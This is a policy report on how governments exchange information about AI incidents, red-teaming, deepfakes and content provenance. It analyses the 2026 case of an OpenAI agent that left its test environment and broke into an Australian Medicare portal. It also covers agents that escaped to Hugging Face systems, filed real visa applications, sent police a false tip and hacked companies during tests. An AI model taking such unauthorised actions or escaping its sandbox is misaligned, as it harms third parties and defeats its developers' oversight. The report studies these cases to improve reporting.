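# Exchange between states on AI incident reporting, red-teaming, deepfake detection and content provenance

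## What governments exchange about AI safety, and why

Governments have begun to exchange information about four areas of artificial intelligence (AI) safety: AI incidents, red-teaming of models, deepfake detection, and content provenance (the origin of pictures, recordings and other media). The United States and China, the two main rivals in AI, agreed only in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

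### The four practices

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harms covered are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells customers to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and one of them ends up in hospital. The pharmacy or the chatbot's developer gives the national regulator a formal account, called an incident report. The regulator can then send other governments a prompt warning, called a notification, so that they can look for the same chatbot in their own countries. It can send the fuller report once the cause is known. It could also report near misses, which are events that could have caused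 such harm but did not, such as when a pharmacist spots the wrong dose before the customer leaves the shop.

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. A tester might pose as a customer and try to get a bank's assistant to reveal somebody else's balance, first in English and then in Swahili. A state can share its method (the questions, scoring rules and test software) or its results for a particular model. It can also take part in a joint exercise, in which bodies from several countries test the same model by an agreed method. Results are more sensitive to share than methods, because a list of the attacks that worked would also help an attacker.

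A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that passes for a record of something real. A common case is a phone call in which a cloned voice asks a grandmother for bail money. Detectors are programs that estimate from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. States can share their detectors, or they can share samples known to be fake or genuine, which other governments can use to train and test their own tools.

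Content provenance is information on a media file's origin and later changes, either attached to the file or recoverable from it. A news photograph, for instance, can carry a signed record of the camera that took it and the edits a picture desk made, and a reader's software can check the signature. Some AI image generators add a watermark, a signal hidden in the content that software can read. States can cooperate on provenance mostly through agreement. They can exchange trust lists, which name the signers whose provenance records a checking tool accepts, or settle on a common standard for labelling AI-made media. Without either, a phone in one country may not recognise a label that satisfies the law in another.

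### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. People often use the first two terms interchangeably. The forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

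According to the forum, information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. It depends on trust and mostly happens before anything has gone wrong, for example when a developer briefs an agency on early findings from its own red-teaming. Incident reporting begins when an event meets set criteria. The report goes one way, usually from a company to an authority, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the event is still going on. The developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of this work.

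The forum therefore warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to a reporting duty, and that receiving reports does not give an office the staff to act on them. It also wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, with near misses left to voluntary channels. This advice suits the forum's members, which are the companies that mandatory rules would bind, and some others in the field would be more reluctant to leave near misses to voluntary channels. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect danger, a practice with no widely adopted equivalent in AI.

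The forum runs its own information-sharing scheme under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Members tell each other about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A recipient may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, a condition diplomats would call a use restriction. The forum reports concrete safety improvements from the first year, though it names none. Governments are not yet part of the scheme, but the forum is exploring how to include them.

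The categories fit exchanges between governments less neatly. A notification follows a specific event, as an incident report does, but no higher authority can compel a state to send one, and the sender may well expect warnings in return. Test methods, detectors and trust lists are closer to information sharing in the forum's sense, because states can exchange them for years without any incident.

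### The path of a report

In the simplest case, the developer or a user of an AI system notices an event and reports it to a national authority. The authority then tells its counterpart abroad, ideally through a contact point, the office in each government that sends and receives notifications. The exchange can also start abroad, when the harm shows up there and the foreign authority has to find the developer's home government. In either case, the information does not reach the other government if nobody notices the event, nobody reports it, or the authority that knows about it does not pass it on.

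AI incidents go unnoticed more often than one might expect, given how closely the software is monitored. Developers screen their models' inputs and outputs with automatic filters and review logs afterwards. But the signs of trouble may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps built on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single party sees them all. They cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases, even though these were faults in running services, which monitoring should be well suited to catch. Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to detect, and sometimes only the people affected can report it.

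An event may go unreported even after someone notices it, because no rule covers it. The European Union's term "serious incident" covers only harm that has already happened. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident", which also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company might have to report such an event to California but not to the EU. Users, academics and other outsiders who notice something often have no duty to report it.

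The last step, in which one government passes information to another, seems to be the weakest. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a programme led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the most evident gaps. The assessment rests on public information up to the end of August 2026. It would not include a confidential arrangement between two allied agencies, so governments may exchange somewhat more than it found.

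### Why borders matter

States need diplomacy on AI safety because AI systems can cause harm outside the countries where companies build them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but the risks affect every country. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

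Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety work, which the developer decides on in one place, but the images can then appear in any country the model reaches. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can cause harm in a country without a local user. For example, an agent inside the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from official papers.

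In such cases the evidence is split between two countries. The country that suffered the harm knows which patients, voters or servers were affected, but the developer's home country is far better placed to demand the logs, question the engineers and order a fix. Most governments are in the weaker position and must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. They need warnings from the developer's home government, and in return they can report failures that nobody at the developer's headquarters has seen.

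Governments also share safety information because the same model runs in many countries at once, and a fault found in one is probably present in the others. A government that hears of the fault early can act before its own citizens are hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Some of the rise must reflect closer attention from the press and from the people who submit cases, and Schwab and colleagues treat such counts as a sign of the trend rather than a full tally.

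### Four regulatory models and the bodies behind them

How much a government knows about AI failures, and how freely it can discuss them, depends a good deal on how it regulates AI at home.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to report serious incidents and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, although in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers who have signed the accompanying code of practice report serious incidents to the office, describing the harm and the chain of events and providing an analysis of the root cause.

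The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but some states have their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two main statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to report safety incidents to the state government. Federal cooperation is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether early access under the order will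 feed into CAISI's testing or run alongside it. A foreign government seeking American incident reports might therefore have to start with California's Office of Emergency Services, while the federal expertise on the same model is at CAISI.

China relies on state filing and approval. Before launch, the provider of a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is the central body and also oversees the labelling of AI-made media. China and the West may differ less in vocabulary than in method. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a July 2026 policy dialogue said the risk categories of the international AI safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law.

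Many other states use voluntary schemes or apply older sector laws to AI. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Reports tend to follow the older channels, so a failure in a bank may be reported to the financial supervisor and a similar failure in a hospital to the health regulator, and no office receives both reports. The United Kingdom also relies on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation, but its UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-known testing bodies, examines frontier models and publishes some of its findings. Testing can reveal incidents as well as prevent them. In July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which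 agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

These governments also tend to use different forums. The United States and the EU often work through the G7 group of large advanced economies, the OECD and a network of AI safety institutes, while China backs the United Nations, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. There are therefore fewer established channels for passing a warning between China and the other two than between the United States and the EU.

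### Reciprocity

Any lasting exchange needs some understanding of what each side owes the other. The standard account, which the political scientist Robert Keohane gave in 1986, distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, each side gives only in return for something of equal value, as when two states trade one test result for another. In diffuse reciprocity, each side contributes to a common practice without keeping a strict balance, as neighbours do when they watch each other's houses. The distinction matters for AI because what governments can offer each other is so unequal. It is hard to say how many Kenyan reports of harm would equal one set of an American developer's logs, so a government that insists on equal value may exchange very little.

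The question is whether governments with different regulatory models can exchange incident warnings, test results, detection tools and provenance standards reciprocally, without checking that each item is worth as much as the last. The AI incidents and agreements of 2025 and 2026 provide some of the evidence. The rest comes from older fields in which states had to decide whether to tell each other about their failures: nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, air crashes, faulty medical devices and cyberattacks.

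## How word of AI incidents reached governments in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal, and the government found out in September. This incident has the fullest public record of the year's cross-border AI incidents because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November. Less is known about three other cases that year, which involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

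### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions of the kind a user might ask, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to rely on published statistics but had trouble finding them. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the model then "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

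The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June. The dates probably differ because it was still 18 June in California.

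Once inside, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government said the portal is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims, payments and personal information.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. It began reviewing old training and evaluation runs only after a second incident, at the company Hugging Face in July. There were billions of runs to check, and OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach internally. The review also found agent activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare and at two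 state bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. There the agents had mostly collected aggregate figures and technical settings, some of them apparently public. OpenAI later reported a sixth government site.

At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph email described a security vulnerability and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting in the Guardian. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but less than three weeks later it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

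Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its security staff opened the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to test the claim on Monday, when the agency's chief information security officer first warned other technology executives of "a potential vulnerability". They confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, the same day.

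The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, around 19 September. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing twelve days earlier. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

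Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). He called it "fundamentally unacceptable", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports, and criticised both the delay and the use of a public inbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

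OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement of 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched the response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. The Australian government has since set up a task force and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

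### Where the 97 days went

From the break-in to the Prime Minister's announcement took 97 days by Australian dates.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia opens the email | 10 to 11 September | almost 36 hours |
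| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 15 to about 19 September | about 4 days |
| The Prime Minister tells the public | about 19 to 24 September | about 5 days |

A working channel for AI incidents between the United States and Australia, with a staffed contact point at each end, would probably have left more than half of the delay in place. Until August nobody knew there was anything to pass on, because OpenAI had not yet looked at its records of what its agents had done. The channel might have helped only if the Hugging Face incident had prompted a general warning in July that OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their tests. That warning could have led Australian agencies to search their server logs, but an agency with no reason to think it was a target might well have done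 nothing.

OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. It said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had treated a first warning as if it had to be a full incident report. Its explanation is hard to reconcile with the short email it sent, whose account of the credentials proved inaccurate. A government channel could have shortened this delay only if OpenAI had told an American authority in August, and no federal law clearly required it to.

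A channel would have helped most in the nine days after the email arrived. The AI Safety Institute in Canberra would have recognised CAISI, the US testing body, as the sender and understood its message. Nobody would have had to find the message in a daily sweep, and the Prime Minister's office could have heard within hours. Services Australia's technicians would still have had to confirm the vulnerability, but they might have worked through the weekend if the warning had been official. The warning would also have had to be passed from Canberra to the two state bodies in Sydney and Melbourne.

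The government could use the last five days as it chose. It had to decide what to say and when. A quicker warning from abroad would have brought that decision forward but not made it easier.

A channel between governments could by itself have saved at most nine of the 97 days. Australia could have saved many of those nine without foreign help by watching the inbox more closely and setting a rule for when to alert ministers. If OpenAI had also reported to its home government as soon as it documented the breach, the channel could have saved up to about 38 days, the whole period from 12 August to 19 September. The value of such a channel therefore depends heavily on how early the sending government hears from its own companies.

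Australia's official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers what AI companies must report and how Australian agencies share information with each other.

### Hugging Face

The incident that prompted OpenAI's review took place in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test environment and ran commands on the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open-source models and data.

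OpenAI was much more forthcoming this time. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company notified the EU AI Office, published a technical report and let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR published its investigation on 26 August. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and it did not email Services Australia for another two.

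There are several possible reasons for the difference. Hugging Face is a well-known company in the same industry and could have disclosed the incident itself, whereas Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. OpenAI also had to consider the AI Act and the AI Office in the EU, though it is disputed whether the Act covered this event. Australia had no comparable law and no obvious place for OpenAI to write to, although a company of OpenAI's size could surely have found a better address than the one it used.

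The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says the voluntary investigations of such incidents yielded concrete lessons for building safer systems but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The AI Office was not satisfied with what OpenAI had told it and opened its own investigation.

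The EU's AI Office knew that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into another organisation's systems, but the published accounts do not mention any warning from the Office to governments outside the EU. If the Australian government had received one before 10 September, it could at least have asked OpenAI whether any Australian systems were affected.

### The visa applications

In the second case, which involved no foreign government, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

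According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, along with other unintended actions by its models. In one of these other incidents, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done.

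As in the Medicare case, finding the breach took longer than any later step. Once it knew, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within a couple of weeks, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to Services Australia. But Anthropic had an easier task, because the victim was in its own country and it was clear whom to call.

The White House's new AI task force quickly said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, with channels for companies to share information on incidents and near misses. American officials should therefore hear about the next incident sooner, but these arrangements do not by themselves oblige them to tell anyone abroad. If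 the form had belonged to the Brazilian or Japanese foreign ministry, that country's government would still have depended on Anthropic being willing to inform it.

### The Gemini test

A model from Gemini, Google's main family of models, hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked it for comment. If Google told any government before then, it did so privately.

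The outside laboratory makes it less clear who should report the incident. In the Medicare case, one company had built the model, run the test and kept the records. Here the laboratory ran the test and presumably saw things that Google did not, Google knew the model, and the three companies had the evidence of what the model had done to them. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to report the incident. If the laboratory and the developer are in different countries, two governments could each be waiting for a report that the other is better placed to get.

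### Who told whom

Governments learned of these incidents mainly from the companies whose models had caused them. OpenAI told Services Australia and the EU AI Office, and Anthropic told the US government and the Philadelphia police. A newspaper forced the disclosure in the Gemini case. According to GovAI, the public has heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, firms that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

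None of the published accounts of the four cases mentions one government warning another, but such warnings could have been given, because intelligence agencies do not publish their correspondence. The Australian Signals Directorate works closely with its American and British counterparts and may have spoken to them at any time after 15 September. The Australian government is unlikely to have first heard of the breach from the US government, since the tabled papers trace the news within the Australian government back to OpenAI's email.

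Public statements were the closest thing to a warning between governments. The UK AI Security Institute published its nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by agents in July, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach at a meeting of the world's governments. A public statement reaches every state, including those no ally would think to call. But it comes only when the speaker is ready to go public, and it has to leave out whatever might help an attacker, which is often what a technician in another country most needs to know.

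Direct agreements between companies and governments could speed up reporting, but the world would need many of them. OpenAI has offered to work with Australia on how "AI developers and governments identify, disclose, and respond to" incidents of this kind, and if the two sides agree on a proper address and a deadline, the next email should arrive sooner. Australia is a rich country whose parliament could summon OpenAI's chief strategy officer to Sydney within two weeks of the announcement. A smaller state whose health portal an agent had entered would have much less influence over the company, and would need separate agreements with Google, Anthropic and every other developer. It might also never hear about incidents elsewhere that were relevant to its own systems. More such incidents are coming to light. EconoTimes mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude reached outside systems during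 cybersecurity tests, and others in which agents read confidential files at Indian businesses.

Australia has begun a forensic investigation of the Medicare portal, which may show, from the victim's side, what the agent did. The EU AI Office is investigating what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face a few weeks later. Both are studying agents from the same company, and each probably has evidence that the other would find useful.

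## The parts of an incident reporting regime

An incident reporting regime is the set of rules and offices through which an authority learns of AI failures. Its design limits what a government can share with other governments, because officials cannot pass on a report that nobody was required to write or a log that a company has deleted.

A regime's purpose shapes most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from its failures, and others to hold companies to account for harm. Few do both, because the two aims often require opposite rules. For example, a nurse who has given the wrong drug will more readily give a full account to a researcher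 than to an official who can fine the hospital.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and this definition is a common starting point. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the full wording, which also covers a series of events and harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The definition counts breaches of labour and intellectual property law as violations of rights.

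The definition covers use as well as malfunction, so fraud committed with a cloned voice counts as an incident even if the voice software worked perfectly. The OECD has a separate term, AI hazard, for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Hazards include near misses and weaknesses that nobody has yet triggered.

A regime limited to realised harm gives companies a fairly clear test and produces few reports. But the authority then hears of a fault only after it has hurt someone, and it gets no reports of near misses, which are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and the ratio for AI may be quite different.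 Still, some of the 2026 incidents resembled near misses, such as the visa applications that the State Department never processed.

The main drawback of including near misses is the number of reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can make serious cases hard to pick out, and that companies will interpret vague ones differently, so nobody can compare the results. A common compromise is to make reporting compulsory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London, recommends this. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal for the United States, under which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving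 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

Loose wording lets companies avoid reporting incidents, whatever the threshold. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Car makers facing federal investigations denied that certain defects were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

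In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions of an AI incident. They found that most definitions written for policy require actual harm, while broader ones, including those used by some public databases, also cover events that could have caused harm. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose in forty pharmacies, one government may record one incident and another forty. Anyone comparing their annual totals could easily conclude that AI was much more dangerous in the second country.

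### Who reports, and how quickly

The developer knows how a model works, and the company that deploys it sees how it affects customers. The Future Society's participants said that confidentiality clauses typically keep each from seeing the other's data. If only developers must report, they will miss harm that never reaches their own records. If only deployers must report, the authority will receive reports from pharmacies and banks that cannot explain what went wrong. If both must report, officials will have to merge duplicates, but that is better than never hearing about an event because each company expected the other to report it, which was the danger in the Gemini test.

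Users and victims are often the first to see harm, but they seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent of the time. A regime can include its own hotline for victims, but it will probably receive more reports if it also requires companies to take complaints and pass on the serious ones.

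Reporting is easier when there is one place to report to. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each one to the right agency. A single point of contact would also help foreign governments that need to pass on a warning.

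A reporting deadline can run from when the incident happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company confirms it. Starting at discovery is fair, since a company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but it is lenient on companies that do not look. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI found the break-in, and a deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened that period. A regime that starts at discovery therefore also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies set targets for the average time they take to detect an incident, with stricter targets for riskier systems.

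A short deadline brings an early warning, but the first report may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause, because they lead either to unreliable reports or to unrealistic demands on staff. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, with a brief report soon after discovery and details later. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues drafted, the authority numbers each case so that it can link later reports to the first. The reporter marks dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. A similar label on the inaccurate statement about credentials in OpenAI's first email to Services Australia would have made the email less misleading.

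### What the report contains

The OECD published its common reporting framework in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. Its staff collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the staff added the other 19 to fill gaps.

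Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The other 22 criteria are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, and a member of the public may well not know which model a chatbot uses. The framework sets a minimum, and a national authority can make more of the criteria mandatory.

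Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's framework with the European Commission's templates and with proposals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Commission focuses on identifying the product and initially asks only for a likely cause, with the definitive cause due in the final report. The OECD and CSET want more analysis of causes from the start, and CSET would also collect detailed technical documentation. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a disagreement about whether reports should contain enough information to explain a failure or only enough to decide whether it deserves an investigation.

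The Commission's templates contain a start date, an end date and a detection date but do not formally define them, so the end date could be the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. These two days might be months apart.

Researchers have also built several taxonomies for sorting incidents. Some sort by cause, such as biased training data, and others by harm, such as financial loss. Sidhu and colleagues see differing taxonomies as less of a problem than differing definitions. A definition determines who has to report, so conflicting definitions cause friction, but one database can apply several taxonomies to the same case. Two governments could therefore keep their own categories and still exchange reports, provided the reports describe the facts fully enough for each government to classify the incidents itself.

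### What evidence companies must keep

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the system did. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record inputs and outputs, the model version, its settings, and any change to the tools an agent may use. They also recommend recording who approved a deployment and which safeguards were in place, and keeping all these records in a form that shows whether anyone has altered them.

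How long companies keep these records matters most when nobody notices an incident at first. If OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare break-in by searching them in August. But keeping everything longer increases the risk to users' privacy, because the logs contain what users typed, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in data that companies have tried to anonymise. Logs can also be incomplete. The memory systems of AI agents were not necessarily built to let an investigator trace each step, especially when several agents work together.

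Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research which found that firms may deliberately document less when they fear that the records will turn up in a lawsuit. AI companies have the same reason to keep fewer records. A retention rule therefore has to specify exactly what they must keep, because otherwise the most cautious lawyers will decide what is kept.

### Who reads the reports and who investigates

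A regulator can act on a report, for example by ordering a recall. Companies may tell it less because of this power, and the regulator may not welcome reports that suggest it has done its job badly. An agency without power over the industry cannot order anything, but it tends to win more trust. The best-known example is the American aviation scheme in which NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator.

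The Future Society's participants observed that much of the technical expertise in AI sits in safety institutes, which have no enforcement powers, while the regulators that have those powers often lack the expertise to interpret a report. Few formal arrangements connect the two. In many countries, a report could reach an office that does not understand it, as OpenAI's email did in Australia, or one without the power to act on it.

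If a company investigates itself, the work can start at once and the investigators already know the system, but they have a stake in the findings. An independent investigator needs access to the model, its logs and the engineers, and few people outside the developers have the skills to use that access. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, takes an approach between these two. It has no regulatory authority, and it lets outside parties, including companies, take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they see what the investigation finds.

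### Punishment and candour

Under mandatory reporting, the law requires a report and usually penalises a company that fails to send one. Under voluntary reporting, the company or person decides whether to report. Either kind can be confidential, meaning the recipient knows who sent the report but does not reveal it. In anonymous reporting, even the recipient does not know who sent the report, so nobody can ask the sender questions.

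A regime that also punishes companies for what they report may receive fewer candid reports. Because an admission could later serve as evidence of negligence, a company's lawyers might send a report that satisfies the law and describes the harm but omits an engineer's warning about the fault two months earlier. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The physicians were only predicting their own behavior, but the effect is plausible.

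One argument against voluntary schemes is that they miss the worst cases. The more serious the harm, the more a company stands to lose from a lawsuit or bad publicity, and the less likely it is to report the incident. Companies can also decline to join. When the American rail regulator set up a confidential scheme modelled on the aviation one, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

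Mandatory reporting has produced more reports, at least in some industries. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report supply 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. A duty to report may also make companies more careful. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. But the number of reports does not measure their quality, and the Future Society's participants worried that companies under a mandate would do just enough to comply.

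Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different events. Penalties make most sense for hiding a death, and a protected channel for a near miss that outsiders would not otherwise discover. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. A company could still struggle to choose between them when it does not yet know whether an event caused harm.

A safe harbour, a rule that protects people or companies from certain penalties if they report, can make the choice to report easier. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If lawmakers made this protection too broad, a company could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. A narrower rule would prevent the report from being used as evidence in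 court but let victims sue on other evidence.

Outside researchers and employees who report problems also need protection. Many developers' terms of service forbid outsiders to test their models for safety flaws, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea and notes that whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because the release may have been legal.

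### How lessons reach the industry

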